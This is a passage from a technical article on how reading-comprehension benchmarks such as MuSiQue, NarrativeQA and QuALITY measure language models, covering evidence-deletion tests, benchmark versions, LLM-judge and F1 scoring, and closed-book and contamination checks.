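I⁺ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly with all the paragraphs, and Hᵢ is the set of gold paragraphs for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without paragraph h, and 0 if it doesn't. The BNR is the share of deletions that make the model fail on a question, averaged over the questions in I⁺. For example, if the model fails after one of two deletions on a two-step question (0.5) and one of four on a four-step question (0.25), the BNR for those two questions is 37.5%. If every step were necessary, it would be 100%.

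Tao and colleagues ran the test on 790 MuSiQue questions with three models. An LLM judge marked the answers.

| Model | All paragraphs | Control | One gold paragraph deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3% | 86.9% | 64.1% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.7% | 87.8% | 68.2% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 86.1% | 87.3% | 64.0% | 28.2% |
| Average | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |

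When a model had answered a question correctly, deleting a piece of the evidence it was supposed to need made it fail only about a quarter of the time. The BNR is a little higher than the fall from 87.4% to 65.4% implies, because it leaves out questions that went from wrong to right after a deletion. Some of those failures are noise, since deleting irrelevant text also turned 2% to 3% of correct answers into wrong ones.

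At most 27.4% of the correctly answered questions can have needed every step, because a question that the model gets wrong after every deletion contributes 100% to the BNR average. The true share is probably lower, since some questions will have needed one paragraph and not the others.

MuSiQue still ranks ahead of its predecessors, as it did in 2021. The BNR was 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, on samples of 300 questions each, though for these two tests the researchers deleted supporting sentences instead of whole paragraphs. However, none of the three tests comes close to requiring the steps its makers intended.

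The three models also score within 2.6 points of each other when given all the paragraphs. With 790 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points for each score and about 1.7 for the difference between two scores, so a 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### The rebuilt questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the same 790 questions to make each step matter. They replaced the people and things in each chain with invented ones, so that a model can't rely on memorized facts. They split some facts into two pieces that a reader has to put together. They also added complete competing chains that lead to a wrong answer and differ from the correct chain in a single relation.

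In one illustration, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, which is in Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. Looking for any manuscript in a museum no longer answers the question of where the son's manuscript is, because there are two.

On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR was 94.4%, and the models scored between 68.5% and 83.5% when given all the paragraphs. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 2.6 points to 15.0, far more than chance would explain. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing chain, so the errors came mostly from these alternatives and were not random. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 100 of the questions and accepted 98.

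Harder questions don't fully explain the higher BNR, which still rose by 67 to 70 points among questions that a model got right in both versions. Deleting irrelevant text from the rebuilt versions left about 90% to 93% of correct answers intact, while deleting gold evidence left about 6%.

Part of the rise is automatic, however. The answer to a rebuilt question is an invented name, which should appear only in the evidence for the last step and perhaps in the question's marking key. Without that evidence, no model could give the right answer, however it reasons. Given the mix of two-, three- and four-step questions, this alone should produce a BNR of about 41%, so the test of whether models need every step is how they do when evidence for the earlier steps is removed.

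### Memory, unmarked evidence and surface cues

A model can still answer correctly after a gold paragraph is deleted for several reasons, all of which could apply to the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died. If the paragraph placing Belfast in Northern Ireland is missing, the model may have learned where Belfast is during training. Another paragraph, not marked as gold, may mention it. Or the model may guess that the answer is in the paragraph about Northern Ireland's currency because the question is about currency.

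Tao and colleagues added their changes one at a time on a smaller sample of 73 questions, which helps to separate these causes:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, three current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and split facts | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with looser competing chains | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
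| The same, with stricter competing chains | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| The same, with both kinds | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Using invented names alone raises the BNR from 23.3% to 57.9%. That rise may not all be due to memory, because about 41 of the 57.9 points should come from the last step, where deletion removes the only mention of the answer. The earlier steps then account for about 17 points out of a possible 59. So with invented names and no competing chains, deleting an earlier step stopped the model from answering correctly only about 29% of the time.

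Memory can't explain that, because Evan Hale is invented. The likely reason is that the invented people and things form a single chain, so the answer must be whatever is at the end, which is the same problem as in the bonobo example. When both kinds of competing chain are added, the same calculation gives about 85% for the earlier steps, so surface cues are the biggest remaining cause once memory is removed.

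It is harder to say how much memory contributes on the original questions, because changing the names removes both what the model remembers about the real people and places and what the other paragraphs happen to mention about them. A model's closed-book score on whole questions isn't a good guide either. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gets an F1 of only 21.7 on MuSiQue from the question alone, but to answer correctly after a deletion, a model needs to remember only one step rather than the whole chain.

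Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, ran a system that searches for passages at each step, and used an LLM to judge whether the passages found so far answered that step. When the passages included the gold paragraph, the LLM still judged the step unanswered in 18.3% of cases. When they didn't include it, the LLM judged the step answered in 15.0% of cases, so an unmarked passage contained the fact.

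The 18.3% matters for the deletion test because deleting a gold paragraph that never stated the fact should barely lower the model's score. The judge was somewhat strict. In a check on 200 cases, it disagreed with people 16 times, and in 12 of those it missed a fact that they found. But *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that gaps are common. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the supplied paragraphs contained enough to answer each of 500 MuSiQue questions, and the model judged them insufficient for 55.4%. If 18.3% of steps have a gap and the gaps fall independently, about 41% of questions would have at least one, which is lower but not wildly different.

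Joren and colleagues also looked at how models answer such questions correctly. They think the main reason is that models sometimes already know the whole answer. In other cases, the model supplies a fact missing from the text. For example, one question is about the original voice of the character whose series *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to. The text calls it a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game is part of the Mickey Mouse series. It's hard to call that cheating, since the same inference would seem sensible from a human reader.

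### What a deletion test can't show

If a model still answers correctly after a paragraph is deleted, we can't tell how it answered when the paragraph was there. It may have read all four paragraphs and followed every step, then relied on memory only when one was missing. Tao and colleagues note that the BNR measures whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence, not whether the model used it. The low BNR therefore doesn't prove that current models can't reason in several steps, and their scores on the rebuilt questions suggest that they often can. But it does mean that a correct answer on MuSiQue is weak evidence of whether a model reasons in several steps.

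The prompt also matters. Tao and colleagues told the models to answer from the passages and output only the answer, but didn't say what to do if information was missing. A model that detected missing information had little choice but to guess, and a well-informed guess is often right. MuSiQue-Full lets models answer that a question is unanswerable, so a current model might do rather better there than its BNR suggests.

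Most of the figures also come from one run per condition. The 790 questions are the ones that could be rebuilt, so they may not be fully typical of MuSiQue.

If an agent that searches step by step beats plain retrieval on MuSiQue, it finds more right answers, and that may be all its users care about. To claim that it does so by following the steps, you would need to run the deletion test on the agent itself, removing one gold paragraph at a time from the collection it searches. For the 790 questions, this means 2,056 extra runs, plus another 2,056 for the control. If that is too expensive, a random sample of 100 questions would be enough to tell a BNR of 27% from one of 90%.

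### Ambiguous and faulty questions

Some MuSiQue questions are flawed, so a model can be marked wrong without having made a mistake. Tao and colleagues started with 80 questions, checked by hand the ones that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and removed seven, which left the sample of 73. One of the seven, "Bancroft's county borders what county?", has several right answers, but the reference accepts only one. Another asks which team the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year plays for. The reference answer is the Egyptian national team, and models that named his club got no credit. A four-step question about coins, the Ajuran Empire and the border of Thailand made no sense.

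Seven faulty questions out of 80 is about 9%, though with a sample this small the true share could be from 4% to 17%. The hand check also covered only questions that nearly every model missed, so it could have overlooked other faulty ones. On the remaining 73 questions, the three current models averaged 94.9%. If faulty questions are about as common in the full set of 790, they would account for more than half of the 12.6 points that the models missed there.

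Ambiguity is probably the most common fault. The Napoleon question is ambiguous because he occupied Vienna in 1805 and again in 1809, but only the first date is marked correct. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four language models to check each MuSiQue question for ambiguity. All four labelled the wording too specific in 11,703 cases, nearly half the benchmark. *MARCH* then kept only questions with two readings that led to different answers, each supported by Wikipedia, and 2,209 remained after further filtering. Five people checked 60 of these and agreed that more than 90% were ambiguous.

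That is about 9% of MuSiQue, but it isn't an estimate of how many questions are ambiguous in practice, since the filtering also removed questions for other reasons. The 20 paragraphs supplied with a question may also make clear which reading is meant. A system that searches all of Wikipedia isn't given those paragraphs, so it can lose points for a correct answer to the other reading.

The questions that the models called ambiguous tended to have more steps, averaging 2.44 against 2.07 for the rest in samples of 1,000 each. When a system does worse on four-step questions than on two-step ones, some of the difference may therefore come from ambiguity in the questions, so it's worth reading a few dozen of the wrong answers before blaming the system's reasoning.

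## Checking which version was run and how answers were scored

Two papers can use different versions of MuSiQue, NarrativeQA or QuALITY and report the scores under the same name. On MuSiQue, for example, one paper may give the model 20 short paragraphs and the other full Wikipedia articles. They may also score the same answer differently. Either difference can easily be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

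### One name, several tests

NarrativeQA has the most versions of the three benchmarks. Kočiský and colleagues originally set two tasks, one where the model answers from the full story and one where it answers from only the plot summary. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from Stanford University, uses the summaries. A summary is roughly a hundredth as long as the average story, so a high NarrativeQA score in HELM isn't evidence that a model can handle long texts.

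Papers that use the stories themselves often take a sample. *LongBench* (2023), a collection of long-text tasks in English and Chinese, includes 200 NarrativeQA questions. The whole collection has 21 tasks and 4,750 test items, according to *MiniLongBench* (2025), a version that takes less compute to run. Li and colleagues used the 200 NarrativeQA questions and count 29,700 tokens in the average text and 63,700 in the longest.

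*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReadAgent and tested it on NarrativeQA's full test set. The average book in that set has 70,619 words, or about 94,000 tokens, which is longer than the longest text in the sample of 200.

Lee and colleagues scored books and film scripts separately. They compared BM25 retrieval of four pages with a version of ReadAgent that looks up as many as three pages, one at a time. ReadAgent led by 7 points on the books and 14 on the scripts when an LLM judged the answers. Its lead can therefore look larger on a sample that contains mostly scripts.

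*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for models with long context windows, uses 100 NarrativeQA questions and cuts the end off each story to reach a chosen length, from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. A typical story has about 75,000 tokens by the paper's count, so at the shortest setting the model gets about a ninth of it. GPT-4o's average on three tests about books, including NarrativeQA, rises from 41.8 at the shortest setting to 59.3 at the longest, presumably because the text cut at the shortest setting contained many of the answers.

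Researchers modify QuALITY less often, but the change can be drastic. When Li and colleagues removed the answer options, GPT-4 with the whole article scored 45.7 by a strict LLM judge. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, which kept the options, PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, scored 85.8%. These scores don't show that PaLM 2-L reads nearly twice as well, because without options, a question about the best description of a person or situation has many reasonable answers that don't match the reference.

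| Version | What the system gets | Size | Length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, full stories | Whole book or script | 46,765 questions | About 60,000 tokens on average, 430,061 at most |
| NarrativeQA, summaries | Plot summary | Same questions | About 650 tokens on average |
| NarrativeQA in *LongBench* | Shorter stories | 200 questions | 29,700 tokens on average, 63,700 at most |
| NarrativeQA in Yen and colleagues | Stories with the end cut off | 100 questions | At most 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, depending on the setting |
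| NarrativeQA in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* | Shorter stories | 40 stories | Below the average for the full set |
| MuSiQue, original | 20 paragraphs | 2,417 development questions | At most about 8,000 tokens |
| MuSiQue in *LongBench* | Full Wikipedia articles | 200 questions | 15,500 tokens on average, 16,000 at most |
| MuSiQue, pooled | Whatever it finds in a merged collection | Varies | Often thousands of paragraphs to search |
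| QuALITY, original | Article and four options | 2,086 development questions | 5,159 tokens on average |
| QuALITY, free text | Article without options | Varies | Same articles |

The number of questions is a better guide to which version was run than the number of documents, which can be misleading. Lee and colleagues list 230 articles in QuALITY's development set, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* uses 115. The larger number probably counts each article twice, once for each of its two question writers.

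### Longer versions of MuSiQue

*LongBench* lengthens MuSiQue by replacing each question's 20 paragraphs with the full Wikipedia articles they came from. It first includes the articles containing the gold evidence, then adds articles the distractors came from until the total reaches a length limit, and finally shuffles them all. Li and colleagues' counts fit this method, since the average of 15,500 tokens is close to the maximum of 16,000.

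The extra text makes the evidence harder to find. GPT-4 scored 66.0 by the strict judge when Li and colleagues gave it only the question and its supporting facts, and 52.0 when they gave it the full context. In the same comparison, its score fell by 9 points on HotpotQA and 11 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Retrieval also becomes harder, because a retrieval program chooses from 20 self-contained paragraphs in the original version but has to split up articles first in this one, which can separate a fact from the name of the person it is about.

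In another way, the longer version may be easier. Trivedi and colleagues used single paragraphs to check for shortcuts, so their checks don't cover the rest of each article. The full article on a city may well mention its country, its currency and the armies that occupied it, so a question meant to need three articles may need only one.

Comparing tests within one table can also be misleading when their texts differ in length. The MuSiQue texts are about 65% longer than the HotpotQA texts, which average 9,400 tokens, so GPT-4's scores of 52.0 on MuSiQue and 83.3 on HotpotQA may not mean that MuSiQue is much harder. Li and colleagues probably took the HotpotQA questions from LongBench-E, a variant with a more even spread of lengths.

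Researchers who study retrieval often use a third version of MuSiQue, in which the system searches a single collection of paragraphs merged from many questions. Merging 1,000 questions gives up to 20,000 paragraphs, two to four of which are gold evidence for any one question. The score then depends heavily on the search and on how many questions went into the collection. Scores from this version are comparable only if the systems searched the same collection.

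LongBench v2 and *LongBench Pro* (2026) have similar names but are separate tests, not updates of the same questions. *LongBench Pro* has 1,500 samples of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

### How the scoring rule changes a result

Lee and colleagues wrote the two judge prompts that Li and colleagues later used. Both prompts include the question, the reference and the system's answer, but not the story. With the strict prompt, the judge decides whether the answer agrees with the reference, yes or no. The lenient prompt also allows "Yes, partially", which the judge is told to choose if the answer overlaps with the reference at all. An answer that contains the reference, or is more specific, gets a full yes.

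The two published scores combine these prompts. An answer is fully right if either prompt produces a full yes, and partly right if the strict prompt produces a no and the lenient one a partial yes. The strict score is the share of answers that are fully right. The lenient score also counts partly right answers at full value, so a system that often gets half of an answer can score very well on it. On the free-text version of QuALITY, the systems PEARL and LongRAG tie at 52.3 on the strict score, but PEARL leads 72.7 to 67.0 on the lenient one.

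The choice between a judge and word overlap matters more. These are two rows from Li and colleagues' NarrativeQA results, both with GPT-4 as the base model:

| System | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the full text | 63.5 | 77.0 | 29.4 |
| ReadAgent | 63.0 | 75.5 | 18.9 |

The two are nearly equal on both judge scores, but ReadAgent's F1 is more than a third lower. Anyone who reported only F1 would probably conclude that ReadAgent's page summaries lose much of the story.

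A difference in answer length could explain this. Suppose an answer contains every word of the reference. Recall is then 1, and precision is r/L, where r is the number of words in the reference and L the number in the answer. The formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2r / (r + L)

If the reference is five words long, a correct answer that contains all five words has an F1 of 1 at five words, 0.5 at 15 words and 0.33 at 25 words. If wrong answers score nothing, correct answers of about 17 words from the full-text system and 28 words from ReadAgent would produce the two F1 scores in the table. Length alone could therefore explain the scores, but this calculation doesn't show that it does. Different wording, such as "Dana's child" for "her son", also lowers the F1 of a correct answer.

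Lee and colleagues saw answer lengths change in this way on QMSum, a test about meeting transcripts. With the same prompt, answers averaged 66 words when based on summaries of all the pages and 49 words when based on one page retrieved by BM25. They say the longer answers lowered ROUGE scores, and that this also applies to their NarrativeQA results. ReadAgent's 14-point lead on the film scripts disappears in ROUGE-L, where both systems score 20.2. With 5,139 questions, the 14-point lead can't be due to chance.

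Overlap scores still have some use. Li and colleagues ran 12 set-ups on NarrativeQA, and ReadAgent came third by the strict judge and ninth by F1. The other 11 are in the same order under both rules, except for one neighbouring pair. F1 seems to work well enough for systems that write in a similar style, but not for ReadAgent, whose style differs. On MuSiQue, where most answers are names or dates, the top four set-ups are the same under both rules, in the same order.

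The prompt can change the style of the answers, and therefore the ranking. Yen and colleagues tested this on questions about novels in which names had been changed, scoring the answers by ROUGE. Adding two example questions and answers to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 29.8 to 48.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 46.4 to 47.2. The examples had a placeholder instead of a document, so they could only show the model what an answer should look like. Nearly all of Gemini's original 17-point lead therefore came from the form of its answers.

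Scoring rules with similar names can also give very different results. For HotpotQA, Yen and colleagues use substring exact match, which gives a point if the reference appears anywhere in the output. It accepts "Oscar is her son", which ordinary exact match rejects, but it also accepts "Oscar is not her son" and favours long answers. For one of their tests, Li and colleagues use a modified F1 that is zero unless the answer contains enough of the reference's keywords.

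### How far to trust an LLM judge

On NarrativeQA, Yen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for fluency. They multiplied the two grades and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. A correct answer with irrelevant additions gets a 2 for correctness, and a partly correct one gets a 1. A score of 50 can therefore mean that half the answers were perfect and half were wrong, or that half were partly correct and half were correct but padded. It isn't comparable with a strict score of 50 from Li and colleagues, which means that half the answers were correct.

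| Model | Token F1 | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 46.5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 43.1 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 43.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores well below Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, on F1. Yen and colleagues found that Claude tended to add conversational text around its answers, which lowers its F1 score. Claude scores higher than Llama when the judge grades the answers, as Yen and colleagues would expect from the models' sizes.

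That is only weak evidence for the judge, because a score can match expectations and still be wrong. With 100 questions, the 6.6-point gap between the two models could also be due to chance. Some of the penalty may be deserved. Yen and colleagues themselves argue that models should lose marks for ignoring instructions, and a user who asked for a short answer might agree. But if the score is meant to show how well a model understood a book, the model shouldn't lose half its marks for adding a polite opening sentence.

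Comparisons with human judgement are better evidence. Yen and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on summaries with people's and found a Cohen's kappa between 0.72 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They checked only ten summaries from each of two tests. Comparing a short answer with a reference should be easier than checking a summary, so the result probably applies to NarrativeQA too. GPT-4 also mostly agreed with people in the benchmark on novels that Yan cites.

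Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, is more sceptical of LLM judges. He cites one study that identified 12 biases in them and another that found a correlation of only 0.55 between human ratings and RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for retrieval systems. RAGAS mostly covers harder judgements than whether two short answers agree, so this low correlation is less worrying here. Roig avoids judges by generating documents from a database, so that a program can get every correct answer from the database. This method can't be used for an existing novel.

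Whether a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they affect both systems equally. Suppose a system answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The measured score is then

score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

If a judge accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b for both systems, the measured gap between them is (a − b) times the true gap. For example, a judge that accepts 92% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones turns a true gap of 10 points into 8.4, but the better system still scores higher on average.

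The ranking can change if the judge makes more errors on one system's answers than on another's. Suppose two systems are both right 65% of the time, and the judge never accepts a wrong answer but accepts 95% of one system's correct answers and 85% of the other's. Their scores will be about 62 and 55. Adding more questions doesn't remove this gap, because the judge's bias stays the same. Someone has to read a sample of each system's answers, perhaps 200, and record how often the judge was wrong for each system.

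A judge may favour answers from its own model family. When every system uses the same base model, as in Li and colleagues' comparison, most of this bias should cancel out. It is a bigger concern when GPT-4o grades its own answers alongside those of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Yen and colleagues' figures show no obvious sign of it. The judge's scores for the two versions of GPT-4o are 8 to 9 points above their F1 scores, compared with 8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16 for Llama 3.1 70B and 27 for Claude. This is a crude check, because the difference also depends on the length of each model's answers.

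A judge given only the reference answer also can't correct a bad reference, so it would probably reject 1809 as the year Napoleon occupied Vienna if the reference didn't include that year.

For NarrativeQA, a judge is still better, provided that the same judge and prompt score every system and someone has checked a sample of the scores by hand. For MuSiQue, token F1 is usually good enough to rank systems that give short answers. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, and if they differ widely, there is good reason to read the answers.

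### What to look up before comparing two papers

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Llama 3.1 8B reads whole NarrativeQA stories and gets a ROUGE-L of 33.8. In Lee and colleagues' results, ReadAgent with PaLM 2-L gets 21.9 on the books. These scores don't show which system reads better, because the first comes from 40 shorter stories and the second from 177 books. Even on the same stories, ROUGE-L would differ if one system wrote longer answers.

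Before comparing scores from two papers, check these details, which are often in an appendix or the published code:

- The number of questions, which split they come from, and whether the paper used all of them.
- The average and maximum length of the texts, and the tokenizer behind the count. The longest NarrativeQA story has 430,061 tokens in the original paper and about 530,000 in Yen and colleagues' count.
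- What happened to texts that were too long, including which end was cut.
- For MuSiQue, whether the system got paragraphs, full articles or a collection to search, and whether the test included unanswerable questions.
- For QuALITY, whether the model saw the options.
- Whether the prompt asked for short answers or included examples.
- The exact scoring rule, and how it handles several references.
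- For an LLM judge, the model and its version, the full prompt, and how partly correct answers count.

If the versions match but the scoring doesn't, the comparison may still be possible. If both systems' answers are published, anyone can rescore them with the same rule, which takes much less work than running the systems again. If the versions differ, at least one of the systems has to be run again.

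## Measuring what a model can answer without the document

A model that scores 90% on questions about a story may have been able to answer half of them without the story. A closed-book run, in which the model gets the question and any answer options but not the document, can show this. The share of questions it gets right is its closed-book score. The run takes very little compute. On QuALITY, for example, a question and its four options are about 1% as long as the article.

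Without the document, a model can still answer correctly by guessing, by using cues in the wording, or by remembering the text or something written about it, such as a plot summary or a review. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on free-text questions. Cues include the right option being more specific or more plausible than the others. A model can also learn the habits of a particular question writer, so Pang and colleagues minimized the overlap in writers between QuALITY's training, development and test sets.

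An experiment with news quizzes helps separate what a model remembers from what it can guess. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo four-option questions from weekly quizzes, without any news articles. It did better on older quizzes, and its accuracy fell sharply for news from around March 2023. On news too recent for its training data, it still scored above the 25% expected from random guessing. Memory can't explain that, and the researchers think common sense helped it rule out wrong options.

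### Closed-book scores on QuALITY

Pang and colleagues tested their 2021 models without the articles to see whether cues in the questions and answer options gave away the answers. DeBERTaV3-large scored 43.3%, only 12 points below its score with excerpts (8 points below on the HARD half), and they suspected that the models weren't making good use of the text. Later models' scores improved far more when they were given the same articles, so that suspicion was probably right.

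Much of that 43.3% seems to come from cues. DeBERTaV3-large was trained on RACE, which has much shorter passages, and then on QuALITY's training questions. Without the RACE training, it scored 39.7% closed-book. RACE uses different passages, so the extra 3.6 points can't come from remembering QuALITY's stories. Training on RACE presumably made the model better at recognizing what a right answer looks like.

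The best source for later models is research on teaching a model new facts, which uses QuALITY to test knowledge. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) took 4,609 questions on 265 articles and added the relevant title and author to each question to identify its article. The closed-book scores were 39.5% for Llama 3 8B (a small open model), 44.8% for GPT-3.5 and 51.3% for GPT-4.

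GPT-4's score is only 8 points above DeBERTaV3-large's 2021 score, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 had memorized the stories. The comparison is rough because DeBERTaV3-large was trained on QuALITY questions, while the later models were given only five worked examples. GPT-4 may therefore have relied less on cues and more on memory than DeBERTaV3-large did.

Yang and colleagues also tested how to train a model to answer questions about these articles without seeing them. When they trained Llama 3 8B further on the articles themselves, its score fell. They then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the articles, about how the people, places and ideas in each article relate to each other. After training on that text, Llama scored 56.2% closed-book. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise, from 39.3% to 57.0%, with text from a cheaper model.

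On short Wikipedia passages, the same approach can make the document almost unnecessary. Tang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on thousands of rewritten versions of 200 SQuAD passages. Its closed-book score rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, nearly matching the 91.4% that the original model scored with the passages in its prompt.

A model trained on a text can't necessarily answer questions about it. Models seem to learn a text much better when their training data includes many different accounts of it. This makes answering from memory a bigger worry for NarrativeQA, with its well-known books and films, than for QuALITY, which consists mostly of obscure science fiction stories.

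The 2026 figures are still for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. Current frontier models can probably answer more questions without the document, so anyone comparing systems on QuALITY should test their own base model closed-book.

It makes sense to include the title and author when testing a model without the document. A model given the script of *Ghostbusters II* can identify the film, but the question "How is Oscar related to Dana?" may not be enough to identify it. Running the test with and without the title also gives a rough estimate of how much memory contributes to the score. Guessing and cues should contribute about the same each time, so any increase with the title is mostly due to memory.

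### Remembering the book or remembering the test

A model may also have seen the test's own questions and answers during training. People usually call this contamination, though some also use the word for memorised source texts. The difference matters because a model that knows a book can answer new questions about it, whereas memorising the test items only helps with those items. Someone who wants a system for discussing famous novels may therefore not mind if it already knows the books.

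A high closed-book score doesn't show whether a model learned the text or was trained on the test questions. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues trained on the test questions, and their models still gained about 17 points, so knowledge of the text is enough to raise the score a lot.

One way to check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions is to write new ones about the same stories. If the model does much worse on these than on equally difficult old ones, it has probably seen the old ones. QuALITY allows another check because the answers to its development set are public, while Pang and colleagues withheld those to the test set. The two sets are about equally hard, with 51% and 49% of their questions labeled HARD, so a closed-book score several points higher on the development set would suggest that its answers had leaked into training.

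### Filtering out what the model already knows

Some researchers remove the questions that a model can answer closed-book. In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025; a different group from GraphReader's) dropped questions from 12 tests if GPT-4o's answer, given without the document, exactly matched the reference.

| Test | Questions | Kept | Share kept, from the counts | Share kept, as printed |
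|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2,300 | 1,036 | 45.0% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | 2,200 | 1,113 | 50.6% | 51% |
| MuSiQue | 2,200 | 1,663 | 75.6% | 78% |
| NarrativeQA | 2,211 | 1,880 | 85.0% | 85% |
| QuALITY | 2,725 | 2,725 | 100% | 100% |

The printed percentage for MuSiQue doesn't match the counts. The percentage is probably wrong, since the counts of kept questions for all 12 tests add up to the printed total of 13,628.

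GPT-4o answered about a quarter of the MuSiQue questions without any of the 20 paragraphs, either from memory or by a good guess. In 2021, a model that saw only the question got an F1 of 4.6 on MuSiQue. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA are still much easier to answer this way, with GPT-4o answering about half the questions in each.

The QuALITY figure can't be a normal closed-book result. Random guessing would have got about 680 of the 2,725 questions right, and GPT-4 got about half right in Yang's experiment. GPT-4o may have declined to choose an option for a story it hadn't been given, or its answers may have been in a form that the scoring rule didn't accept. The filter removed nothing, so any QuALITY result based on the "filtered" questions still includes questions that GPT-4o could answer by guessing or from memory.

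Exact match also makes the filter too weak for free-text answers. If GPT-4o remembers *Ghostbusters II* but answers "Dana's son" instead of "her son", the filter keeps the question as one that needs the document. Even with the story in the prompt, GPT-4o matched the reference on only 558 of the 1,880 remaining NarrativeQA questions. The 15% that the filter removed is therefore best read as a minimum for the share that GPT-4o can answer without the document.

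Li, Cao and colleagues chose a strict rule so that a match would show full knowledge of the answer. But a strict rule makes the filter more likely to keep questions that the model can already answer, which is the mistake that matters in a filter. An LLM judge with a lenient prompt would be a better choice for filtering, even for researchers who score the main results strictly.

### Filters that use several models

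Two 2026 tests filter questions with three models instead of one. For *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about 24 invented case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. They dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without the file.

No model can have remembered these files, because they were new. Chance doesn't explain many of the 190 either. In the largest group, 392 questions with one right answer out of six, at least two of three random guessers would be right on about 29 questions (7%). Cues and common sense probably explain much of the rest. Invented documents therefore need a closed-book run too.

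After filtering, the same models' closed-book accuracy was around 5%. Moharir and colleagues point out that this is too low because they had just removed the questions these models tended to get right. An unbiased figure requires a model that wasn't used for the filtering.

For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote 779 four-option questions about 61 films released between 1929 and 1963. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.8%. These scores are probably the best recent hint of what frontier models would know about NarrativeQA's film scripts, though many of NarrativeQA's films are newer and its questions have no answer options.

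They then removed the questions that most of the three models got right, until the average score fell to 25%, which left 628 questions. These figures imply that all three models had correctly answered nearly all of the 151 removed questions. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 12 questions.

Removing questions until the models' average accuracy falls to 25%, which is chance, is better than removing every question that a model gets right, because many correct answers are lucky guesses. Even at that average, the models may remember some of the remaining answers and do worse than chance on other questions.

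Five other models, all smaller than the three used for filtering, scored between 20% and 27% closed-book on the filtered set, so the filter worked for them as well. A stronger model released later could still answer more of the questions without the document.

### Correcting a score for prior knowledge

It is also possible to keep all the questions and adjust the score. If s is the score with the document and c is the closed-book score of the same base model, both written as fractions, the adjusted score is

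adjusted score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two systems score 90% and 85% on 100 questions, and the base model they share can answer 50 of those questions closed-book. Of the other 50, the first system answers 40, or 80%, and the second answers 35, or 70%. The gap between the systems on these 50 questions is 10 points, compared with 5 on the full set.

The adjustment widens the gap between the two systems, but the larger gap isn't stronger evidence of a difference, because the adjustment divides both the gap and its standard error by 1 − c. The order of the systems also stays the same, as long as c is the same for both.

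The calculation assumes that a system with the document still correctly answers every question the model could answer without it. Random guessing doesn't bias the result. Suppose the model knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Its closed-book score is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4, or 50%. If the document lets the model answer 80% of the questions it didn't know, and it guesses on the others, its score is 1/3 + 2/3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 90%. From these two scores, the formula recovers the 80%.

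The formula fails when the document, or the procedure that selects from it, causes the model to miss questions it could answer without the document. This can easily happen if retrieval finds the wrong passages and the model is told to use only those. Suppose the first system missed 5 of the 50 questions the model could already answer, and the second missed 10. To score 90% and 85% overall, each must have answered 45 of the other 50 correctly. Both therefore scored 90% on the questions the model couldn't already answer, not the 80% and 70% the formula gives.

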